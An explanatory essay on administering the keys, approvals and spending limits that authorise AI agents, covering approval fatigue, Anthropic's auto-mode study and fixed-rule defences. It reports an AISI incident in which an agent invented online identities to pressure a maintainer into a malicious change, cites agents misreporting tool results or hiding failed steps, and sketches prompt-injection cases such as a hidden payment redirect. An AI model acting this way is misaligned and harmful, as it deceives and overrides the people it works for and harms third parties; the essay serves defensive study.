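# Who should administer the keys that authorise AI processes when people cannot keep pace

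## What does it mean to hold the keys that authorise an AI process?

The keys that authorise an AI process are the secrets and signed permissions it needs to act, or to run at all. For example, a database answers a query only after checking a password or a signature, and a cloud company rents out machines only to an account with permission to pay. Administering the keys means issuing them, setting their limits, approving their use, replacing and withdrawing them, and changing the rules for doing so. People have done most of this work, with some automation. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools, accounts or other software. They make the work harder for people to keep up with because they can act faster than a person can read.

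Suppose a company's billing software has begun to charge some customers twice, and an employee tells an agent to find and repair the fault. The agent needs to read the billing database to see which invoices went wrong, rent computing power to rerun a month of invoices on a copy, and change the live software that sends invoices. These permissions carry very different risks. A mistake in reading can leak customers' records, while a mistake in renting costs money, usually a limited amount. A bad change to the live software reaches every customer at the next billing run.

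### Keys, signatures and permission

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a cryptographic key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against a thief who knows the combination. More exactly, a key is a value used in a mathematical operation that only someone who knows the value can repeat, reverse or check.

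The most useful keys for authorising agents come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it, and nobody can work out the private key from the public one. To sign a request, the agent's software combines the request with the private key to produce a string of data called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact request. If someone changes the sum in the request from 500 dollars to 5,000, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the request came from somebody with the private key and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that the rightful owner used the key, because a signature made by a thief with the same key would also pass the check.

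A certification authority, a service that vouches for identities, shows whose public key it is by signing a certificate that ties the key to a name. The database's software checks the certificate with the authority's public key, then checks the request with the public key inside the certificate. Longer chains of authority repeat this step.

All of this serves authentication, which establishes who is asking. Authorisation determines what the asker may do, and normally comes second. A guard checks a visitor's identity card, then finds out whether that visitor may enter the locked room, and only then hands over the key. The billing agent can prove its identity and still not be allowed to export the customer list.

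In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should decide separately whether to authorise each tool call an agent makes. They describe a call by seven items: the chain of parties whose authority it uses, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope (the actions, resources and amounts that the key covers), the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. That evidence matters if, for example, an agent tries to refund a customer because the customer's complaint contains an instruction to do so. The agent's credential is valid, but nobody entitled to authorise the refund has done so.

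Much current practice is cruder than this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, describes people lending agents their own passwords and developers giving them static API keys, which are long-lived strings that give anyone with a copy broad access to a service. If an agent used a lent password to change the live software at three in the morning, the company's logs would show the employee making the change. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body. South wants to replace it with delegation, in which a credential names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it.

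An agent can hold a key that the language model inside it cannot read. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, forbids giving the model access to the key. The model picks an action and the software around it presents the credential, so hostile text cannot trick the model into giving the key away. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and continues it under another name.

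### Three kinds of key

A key can cover one act, a whole task, or the running of the hardware underneath.

Approval of a single action is the narrowest form of authorisation. In the billing example, an engineer looks at the exact change to the live software and signs it, and the signature is valid only for that change. A task credential covers more. It is digital proof of what an agent may do and on whose behalf, and the agent needs no further permission within its limits. The employee might give the agent a credential to read invoices for the afternoon.

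The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, covers purchases made with the user present and with the user absent. A user who is present sees the finished order and signs it. A user who will be absent signs a set of limits in advance, in a document that also contains the agent's public key. The agent later assembles an order and signs it with its own private key, and the seller receives both documents so that its software can check the order against the limits. Renting machines for the billing repair could work this way, with a price cap, a list of suppliers and an early expiry. The specification requires the consent screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model. It also forbids the agent from presenting the signed limits again unless the first attempt was rejected, because otherwise one permission to spend 500 dollars could pay for several orders.

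A run licence works at a lower level. It is a signed permission that hardware needs to keep computing, valid for a limited time or amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations on an AI chip, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another. If the licence for the rented machines lapsed halfway through the rerun of the invoices, the work there would stop, whatever the agent's other credentials allowed. But a licence for general use of the chip does not determine which databases the agent may read.

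Such licences for AI chips are proposals, and their designers differ over whose signature should count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers one version that any one of a set of governments could sign and another that all or a majority of them would have to sign. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also raises the possibility of requiring several independent parties to agree. A quorum is the number of key holders who must agree before an action goes ahead, and it can apply to any of the three kinds of key.

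### The jobs of key administration

Using a key is separate from administering it. Barker and Barker say that a device or software process may own and use a key, but they make a human sponsor responsible for managing it, such as by generating or replacing it. They also observe that organisations often need an automated system to run key management, so software that issues and renews keys is not new. AI agents reopen the question of how much of the decision-making about keys should also be automated.

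"Managing" covers several jobs, and in the billing company they might fall to quite different parties.

| Job | What it involves | Who might hold it in the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Creating a key and giving it to an agent | An automatic credential service, when the repair task opens |
| Scope | Setting the actions, resources and amounts the key covers | The database's owner for reading; a finance manager for the rental budget |
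| Approve | Deciding whether a requested action may go ahead | The engineer on call, for changes to live software |
| Replace | Exchanging a key for a new one before it expires or after a leak | The credential service, every hour |
| Revoke | Withdrawing a key before it would expire | The security team, or a monitoring program that detects odd queries |
| Recover | Restoring control after the loss or theft of a key | Two officers with backups in separate safes |
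| Change the rules | Altering the policy, including who does the other jobs | The head of security, with the board's consent |

The approver is whoever or whatever does the third job. South explains that security engineers already divide that job in two. A decision point compares the request with the policy and returns "permit" or "deny", and an enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the database, then passes or blocks the request. The company could replace the decision point, which might be an engineer, a rule or a model, without changing the gateway.

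The company has to keep reviewing the scope it sets. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's reach grows whenever somebody connects it to a new tool, even if its credential stays the same, and they would require fresh approval or a new scope at that point. Revocation is also difficult, because the billing agent may have passed part of its authority to helper agents, and some kinds of credential let it do this without contacting the original issuer. South finds no clear and immediate way to revoke authority down such a chain, and suggests credentials that permit only a fixed number of operations, to limit the damage if revocation comes late.

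Official guidance has not yet settled these matters for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how an agent should prove its authority for a specific act. NCCoE has released a summary of the replies on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is its term for AI), and still invites comments there.

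### From root key to action

The jobs form a chain: root key → policy → short-lived credential → action. In the billing company, the chain could work as follows.

1. The root key is the company's top signing key, from which all its other keys draw their authority. Two security officers keep it offline. They use it a few times a year, to sign the policy and to sign the certificate of the credential service.
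2. The policy states what repair agents may do: read invoices, spend up to 500 dollars on rented machines, and change live software only with an engineer's signature.
3. When the employee assigns the task, the credential service checks the agent's software and surroundings, looks up the policy and signs a credential that lasts an hour. It names the agent, the employee and the scope.
4. The agent signs a request to read November's invoices and attaches the credential. The gateway checks the request against the credential, the credential against the service's certificate, and the certificate against the root. If the policy also permits the read, the gateway lets it through.

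Authority should narrow each time it is delegated. If the billing agent asks a helper to read error logs, the helper should get access to the logs and nothing else. Surapani and colleagues use "authority drift" for the common failure in which the permission at the end of the chain is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one somebody originally granted.

Investigators can follow the same chain upwards. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how this would work in a case of unauthorised access to a network. The signature on the act identifies the credential, which leads back through the delegations to a master key, and the master key leads to a human principal. This helps assign responsibility, but a valid chain doesn't show whether the act was wise. If the right engineer signed it, a change that doubles every customer's bill will pass verification just as a change that fixes the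 fault would.

Power over the chain increases towards the top. The engineer can refuse one change, but whoever rewrites the policy can remove the requirement for the engineer's approval. Whoever controls the root key can replace both the policy and the credential service.

### Before, during and after the act

An approver can make a difference only if the decision comes in time. When approval is required before the act, the agent waits until the answer is yes. With supervision during the act, the agent proceeds while a person or a program watches and can interrupt. Review after the act relies on records, and the reviewer may reverse what happened, withdraw a key or assign blame. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists close equivalents (in-the-loop approval, on-the-loop monitoring and batch review) and bases the choice among them on an action's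 risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly divides oversight into real-time, continuous and retrospective forms.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that, while an action awaits approval, an agent suspend only the steps that depend on it and recheck those steps against current conditions once the answer arrives. While the engineer considers the change to the live software, the billing agent could keep testing invoices on its copy.

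At machine speed, an AI process acts too fast for a person to judge and approve each act before it takes effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a bounded class of actions that the machine may take at once and auditors check afterwards. Actions outside the envelope need approval first, and if they cannot wait, the machine must not take them. An action qualifies for the envelope if the organisation can undo it in a time it can tolerate. Renting machines under a cap passes this test easily enough. Changing the live software is a harder case, because engineers can restore yesterday's code in minutes but cannot unsend ten thousand wrong invoices. Reading the database is harder still, because no rollback makes leaked records secret again.

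### Who could hold the keys

Any of five kinds of holder could in principle do any of the seven jobs, and a single company may use several kinds at once.

- People: employees, managers or officials set the limits, sign approvals or keep the root key themselves.
- Fixed rules: somebody writes the permissions in advance, and ordinary software or hardware enforces them without judgement at the time.
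- Another AI system: a model acts as an AI approver, reading each request and allowing or refusing it.
- Several AI systems together: a group of models shares the decision, and an action goes ahead only when a quorum of them agrees.
- Outside bodies: an independent organisation issues or withholds the keys, as in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), where a national regulator or a treaty body would grant the run licences for AI chips.

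## How far does human approval fall behind?

People worried that machines would act too fast for their supervisors long before software had credentials. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the problem in a 1959 lecture, published in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He warned that a machine might finish its task long before anyone understood how it worked, and that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" simply because people act slowly. He compared the operator to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react and stop.

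Wiener also saw a problem that faster reactions would not solve. An operator may have a working off switch but not know until too late that it is time to use it. Similarly, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but be unable to stand, because the patient cannot sense where their limbs are. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running a program for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they should be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

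Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist whose checkers program had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, from Today in Science History, quotes him as insisting that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Wiener had rejected this view in the lecture. But even if Samuel was right, the problem of speed remains, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner programmed it to do.

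In comments on Wiener's work for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified" and considered the computer's speed, a million times that of the brain, one of its benefits. This was a fair judgement for the machines of 1981. Samuel also observed that connecting computers to the physical world had proved much harder than people expected in the 1950s, which had slowed the development of the automatic factory. An agent with keys to a billing database and a payment account doesn't face that obstacle.

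### Delay, volume and understanding

Human approval can fall short in three ways, which call for different remedies. Reviewers may not answer in time, they may receive more requests than they can read, or they may answer promptly but be unable to tell what they are allowing. Hiring more reviewers helps with the second problem but does very little for the third.

Approval is often late because nobody is there to give it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customers' stories, one user describes leaving an agent working from ten at night until five in the morning and finding three proposed code changes at the end. If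 that agent had needed permission at five past ten, it would have done nothing all night.

Waiting for approval can also do harm, so requiring a signature for every action is safe only where delay does no harm. Suppose the billing agent from the previous section has a correct repair ready at 11 p.m., but the engineer who must sign the change is asleep. The next billing run starts at midnight and charges customers twice again.

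The volume problem is easiest to see with numbers. Say the company runs 50 agents, each makes one request a minute, and a review takes 20 seconds. One person can then review three requests a minute, and the number of people needed is:

reviewers = requests per minute × seconds per review ÷ 60 = 50 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7

So the company needs 17 reviewers at a time, or 51 working in three shifts around the clock, before allowing for breaks and weekends. Seventeen reviewers can handle 51 requests a minute and 50 arrive, so any random burst creates a queue that takes a while to clear. If the agents become ten times faster, the company needs 167 reviewers at a time.

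With a single reviewer, the company must either let most requests through unread or make the agents wait. If the agents don't wait, the reviewer can check only three requests in every 50, or 6%, and the share falls to 0.6% if the agents work ten times as fast. If every agent must wait for approval, 50 agents share three approvals a minute, so each acts about once every 17 minutes and loses most of the speed that made the agents attractive.

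*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed, well before anything goes wrong. That is plausible, because an overloaded reviewer still approves requests, and the company's log shows a person's name beside every action whether or not that person read the request.

The sum also assumes that 20 seconds is enough to judge a request. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what a reviewer would have to follow to judge an agent's request properly: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the values it passes to them, its plans, and its exchanges with other parts of the system. Some of this material changes or disappears as the agent works, and some is false, because agents can misreport what a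 tool returned or conceal that a step failed. An engineer who reads "run the invoice script on the November table" needs to know whether that table is the copy or the original, and the request may not show which.

If a proper review takes a minute rather than 20 seconds, the company needs 50 full-time reviewers for 50 agents, one for each.

### What 1,053 testers let through

Before Anthropic stopped asking users to approve each action by default and introduced an AI approver called auto mode instead, it ran a large experiment on how well people judge the requests they actually read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results.

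Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming tasks with Claude Code, which showed them its usual permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the AI approver.

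The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI approver blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the AI approver stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | AI approver blocked | AI approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
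| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People let through 86% of the harmful requests, while the AI approver let through 11%. Of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the AI approver, the testers caught 6, about 5%. Adding the testers as a second line of defence would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI approver's rate stayed level. At three requests a minute, the billing company's reviewer would reach the fiftieth request in about 17 minutes. The comparison is rough because the testers had programming to do between prompts.

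Fatigue cannot account for most of the failures, even if it explains that decline. Testers who had barely started already let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Rest breaks would not fix two other possible causes: testers may have assumed from the start that the prompts were a formality, or may not have recognised the command as dangerous, though Anthropic describes it as clearly so.

The study's design limits what can be concluded from these figures. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, so they had nothing to lose if it broke. An engineer protecting their own company's billing system would probably check more carefully. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people,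 and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

A larger gap is that Anthropic does not report what share of harmless requests each approver refused in this test. An approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also comparing its own new product with the habit it wanted customers to drop. The 13.6% is good evidence about people clicking through routine prompts while busy with something else, but it is little evidence of what a careful expert can do with one important request.

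Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work at hand. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so it cannot show how often harm occurs overall in either mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

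### Why people read plans and click through prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure alone does not prove they are careless. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3% of the requests were harmful, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A test like the planted command is needed to distinguish reviewers who agree with a request from those who have stopped reading.

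However, when Claude Code presents plans for whole pieces of work, users reject 39% of them, thirteen times the rate at which the same population of users rejects its prompts.

The most likely reason is that users can understand a plan well enough to judge it. "Recalculate November on a copy, then change how the live software rounds tax" describes the repair in the terms the employee used to ask for it, and the employee may know at once that tax has nothing to do with the fault. The commands that carry out the plan are harder to judge because they are long strings of file names and options. Plans also come up for approval less often. Refusing one wastes little because the work hasn't started, whereas refusing a command holds up a half-finished task.

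Still, a 39% rejection rate does not measure safety. Many of those users presumably wanted a different design or had explained themselves badly, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many they would catch. An agent can also act badly after proposing a good plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, which is risky when the agent can change course halfway. The contrast does suggest that people have useful judgement about aims and methods, and that a stream of small technical questions wastes it. A company could ask its staff to approve plans and have something else check that each action stays within the plan.

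Users have meanwhile found their own ways to avoid the prompts, such as allow-rules, which give standing permission for a type of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command, and another 43% who allow any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first in practice, because a Python program can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

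About 62% of users had at some point told the software to stop asking about shell commands or switched to a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safer way to avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions cannot affect anything outside. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, which takes much more work than typing one rule.

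The approval system formally requires a person to authorise each act, but people are asked so often that they issue a broad key with no expiry date, probably in a moment of irritation. The key remains in force long after they have forgotten it, so the acts it covers go ahead without individual approval.

### How approval wears out

This decline in attention is usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability in approving actions one by one. Mitchell and colleagues explain most fully how it develops.

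The argument starts with the user's double role. The employee who wants the billing fault repaired must also stop the repair if it goes wrong, and every approval brings the task closer to completion. The argument also draws on well-known habits of mind. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they agree more readily with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, and people do not easily switch to deliberate thinking for the one request in a hundred that needs it. Over time, supervisors may also lose the skills they need to step in.

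The paper's most worrying suggestion is that training could weaken human review. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that a model did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their decisions will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make reviewers less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed system. Each step is plausible, though, and a developer could check for the loop by comparing approvals with an independent judgement of the same actions.

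If attention runs out, asking for less of it may be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation of 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, most of them hard cases. A program scores each action for risk and either allows it or sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* requests and then tires, so that the chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is:

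r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to the twenty-fifth request, 90% at the thirtieth, and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards. When the program sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, that figure fell to 42%, even though the program wrongly allowed some dangerous actions without asking. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions for review, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

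Turan says that this result follows from the fatigue curve, which is assumed, not measured in real people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which looks very generous beside Anthropic's testers, who blocked about 17% at the start. The simulation does show that asking a person about everything is not necessarily as cautious as it appears. But reducing the number of requests will not make people good reviewers if they are poor ones even when fresh.

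Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose to change the work itself as well as the amount of it. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's. They could review related changes together as a finished batch, take compulsory breaks, and rotate between tasks. The employee who wants the repair should not approve it. A company could also plant known errors among the requests and count how many its reviewers catch, which is in effect what Anthropic did to its testers. Planted errors seem the most useful of these measures to a company that relies on human approval today, because they let it measure how often its own staff miss errors on its own systems. Amazon's agent service already goes modestly beyond yes or no by letting the person change the details of a proposed action before it runs.

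Nearly all of these measures take time. Breaks, second reviewers and written judgements reduce the number of requests each person can handle, so a company that uses them to restore reviewers' understanding makes its volume problem worse unless it also sends people far fewer requests.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action that is about to happen. Their evidence of lasting harm to people's thinking is weaker than their argument needs. It includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI help, which is a different task from approving database commands. Their narrower point about authorisation is well supported, including by Anthropic's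 figures, which show that Claude Code's users adapted to the approval prompts by turning them off.

### A reviewer who refused

A case from July 2026 shows human approval working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given AI agents a cyber security challenge with open internet access and some of the usual safety filters deliberately turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised that the change was malicious and refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world.

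The maintainer's position differed from that of Anthropic's testers in almost every way that seems to matter. The proposal concerned the maintainer's own project, it came from outside, and accepting it would not have finished any task the maintainer was working on. The agent also had no other way into the project's code, so it had to persuade the maintainer, who was free to refuse.

Prior approval had stopped the malicious change, but AISI's supervision of its own agents while they were acting was up to three days late. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and staff learned of it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. They shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

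One refusal is not enough to estimate a miss rate, and nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted the same proposal. AISI calls the margin narrow in several of these cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The agent could not forge the maintainer's approval, so it put pressure on the maintainer instead. Anyone who holds a key that an agent needs may face the same kind of pressure.

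## How much can fixed rules decide in advance?

With a fixed rule such as a spending limit, a person decides once, and ordinary software applies that decision to every request, however fast the requests arrive. An agent can pressure a person who holds a key to make an exception, but the software applies the limit whatever the agent says.

Suppose the billing company's finance manager writes a rule for the repair agent's machine rentals. The agent may use two named suppliers and spend at most 200 dollars on one rental and 500 dollars on the whole task. It may make at most ten requests an hour and may not send customers' names to the rented machines. The agent has already spent 410 dollars when it asks to rent another machine for 120 dollars. The gateway verifies the signature and the credential, and the policy software then checks the request against the limits.

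| Check | Limit | This request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Renting machines | Renting a machine | Pass |
| Destination | Two named suppliers | One of the two | Pass |
| Data | Invoices without names | A copy with the names removed | Pass |
| Rate | 10 requests an hour | The third this hour | Pass |
| Price | 200 dollars a rental | 120 dollars | Pass |
| Total | 500 dollars a task | 410 + 120 = 530 dollars | Fail |

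One failure is enough, so the gateway blocks the request without human review and returns the reason. The agent can look for a machine at 90 dollars or less, or ask the finance manager for a higher limit.

The check on the total is the hardest to build, because it depends on earlier requests. *Trident* (2026), a design for protecting agents that read untrusted text, gives the example of several payments that each stay under a cap but exceed it together, so its rules keep a record of earlier calls. Even with a record, two requests for 60 dollars that arrive at once can both pass if the software compares each with the 410 dollars already spent, which brings the total to 530. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money for one request before it considers the other. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

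The checks also have to run outside the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested models whose instructions listed the tools they could use and prohibited all others, and found that the models did not reliably obey. The researchers then used a proxy, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools, to enforce the list. The proxy hid forbidden tools from the model and checked each call again, and unauthorised calls fell to 0%. This result follows from the design, because the proxy stops a forbidden call from reaching the tool whether the model misunderstands its instructions, follows an attacker's or has aims of its own, provided that nobody has stolen the signing key or tampered with the list of tools.

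### Written limits, stated intent and unusual requests

South calls the finance manager's method "policy as code". The precision of such limits depends on the agent's tools, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the trade-off. An agent with a fixed set of tools is easy to control but can do only what the tools allow. One that can write and run programs is far more flexible, but the rules around it can usually cover only broad matters, such as which folders and networks it may reach.

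Even a rule that fixes which tools an agent may use can be too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which an agent must read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. The right call and the wrong call use the same tool with different details, so a rule based only on the tool's name must allow both or block both.

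*Ajar* measures how much unneeded authority a defence leaves open. The program offers the defence calls that the task does not require, including ones the agent never proposed, and gives each a weight for the harm it could do. The weight is 1 for a reversible read that affects only the user and 27 for an irreversible action that affects funds or third parties. The score is:

leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

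With nine harmless reads and one transfer of money, a defence that blocks every read but allows the transfer scores 27/36, or 75%, while one that does the opposite scores 9/36, or 25%. Across 97 tasks, two of the five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested had leakage within 0.009 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the one with slightly less leakage completed 37 percentage points more tasks. So a company that finds its agents hampered may not need to give them more authority, because the problem may be that its rules fit the work badly.

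Intent-based authorisation is meant to improve the fit. The user approves a goal in plain language, such as "repair November's double charges", and the system turns it into specific permissions. South proposes using AI to translate the goal and ordinary software to enforce the permissions, so that the agent stays within its limits even if it misreads the user's wishes. However, the user has approved only the goal, and the software will enforce any mistake the model makes in translating it.

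*Trident* limits what can go wrong in the translation. The model that writes the rules sees only the user's request, the administrator's top-level policy and the descriptions of the tools. It finishes before the agent opens an email or file, so hostile text cannot influence it, and nothing it writes can exceed the administrator's policy. A separate model without any permissions reads the untrusted text. It passes the planning model only answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no, and the system counts the information in them:

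courses of action open to the attacker ≤ 2^(β+σ)

Here β is the number of bits in the answers and σ the number in other signals that an attacker can trigger, such as a refused call. With three yes-or-no answers and no other signals, an attacker who controls the text can steer the agent into at most eight different sequences of actions. Some of these could still be harmful, so the administrator's policy has to limit the damage any of them could do. On 45 tasks that the designers wrote, the system completed between 54% and 74% while under attack, depending on the model. That was better on average than the other defences they tried.

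Risk-based authorisation approves routine requests automatically and refers unusual ones to a person. South recommends an existing standard that sends the request to the person's own device while the agent carries on with other work. Somebody has to define "unusual", and the simplest way is to write another fixed rule. OpenCode, one of the programming agents that *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, allows everything inside the project's folder by default. It prompts the user when the agent tries to access files outside the folder, tries to open a type of file that often contains passwords, or gets stuck in a loop.

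OpenCode also keeps standing permissions fairly narrow. If a user chooses "always allow" for a command that saves a version of the code, the permission covers other saves but not the program's other functions. However, OpenCode has no list of dangerous commands, so by default a command run inside the project's folder can destroy the project without needing approval. A company could use a model to detect requests that such rules miss, but that model would be an AI approver with its own miss rate.

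### What a helper agent should inherit

Limiting one agent does little if it can pass a task to another agent with looser limits, so a helper agent should get only the part of its parent's authority that the subtask needs. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats each delegation as a contract whose conditions the system rechecks whenever the helper acts. For example, a permission might expire after ten seconds or hold only on secure hardware.

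Spending limits need particular care because they add up across helpers. If the billing agent has a 500-dollar limit and gives the same limit to each of five helpers, the helpers could together spend 2,500 dollars. Each helper obeys its own limit, and no credential is broader than the parent's, but the total is five times what the finance manager intended. The helpers therefore have to draw on one shared budget.

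A more serious failure occurs when the helper has its own authority. Suppose the billing agent is only allowed to read invoices, but the company also runs a release agent that can change the live software. If the billing agent asks for a change and the release agent complies, the gateway receives a valid request from an agent entitled to make it. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* does not defend against this.

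The problem is much older than AI agents. Norm Hardy, a systems architect, named it in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept statistics about its use. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user, who had no right to touch the billing records, gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

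The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had permissions from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. It was supposed to use its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the debugging output. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must give the compiler a capability for that file, which a user without access does not have.

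Prompt injection is a form of the same problem, as Surapani and colleagues argue, because hostile text, such as a refund instruction in a customer's complaint, induces the agent to use the employee's authority. Capabilities alone do not solve this. Programmers could specify which capability the compiler should use for each file, but a language model reads the employee's instruction and the complaint as one text and may pick the wrong capability.

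A rule can instead restrict where the details of an action come from. *Trident* gives the example of a request to "take care of" a caterer's email, in which an attacker has inserted new bank details. Before the agent reads the email, the system fixes a rule that allows one payment of at most 5,000 dollars, to an account that is filled in later from the company's own supplier records. The email can affect which supplier the agent pays but cannot introduce a new account. The amount is less well protected because no trusted record contains it, so a false invoice could still lead the agent to pay a genuine supplier up to 5,000 dollars.

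*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of agents. Its rules take effect when information follows a certain path between databases, agents and tools. The billing company could block any change to live software if the request began with text from a customer, no matter how many agents had handled it since. The rule would have to apply even when a helper rewrites the complaint in its own words, so the software must record where information came from at every step.

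### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets gave software authority to act at machine speed long before companies gave it to AI agents. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a limit fixed in advance, as well as apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. People remain responsible for the limits that the software applies, because the broker must keep its financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", review them every year and have its chief executive certify them.

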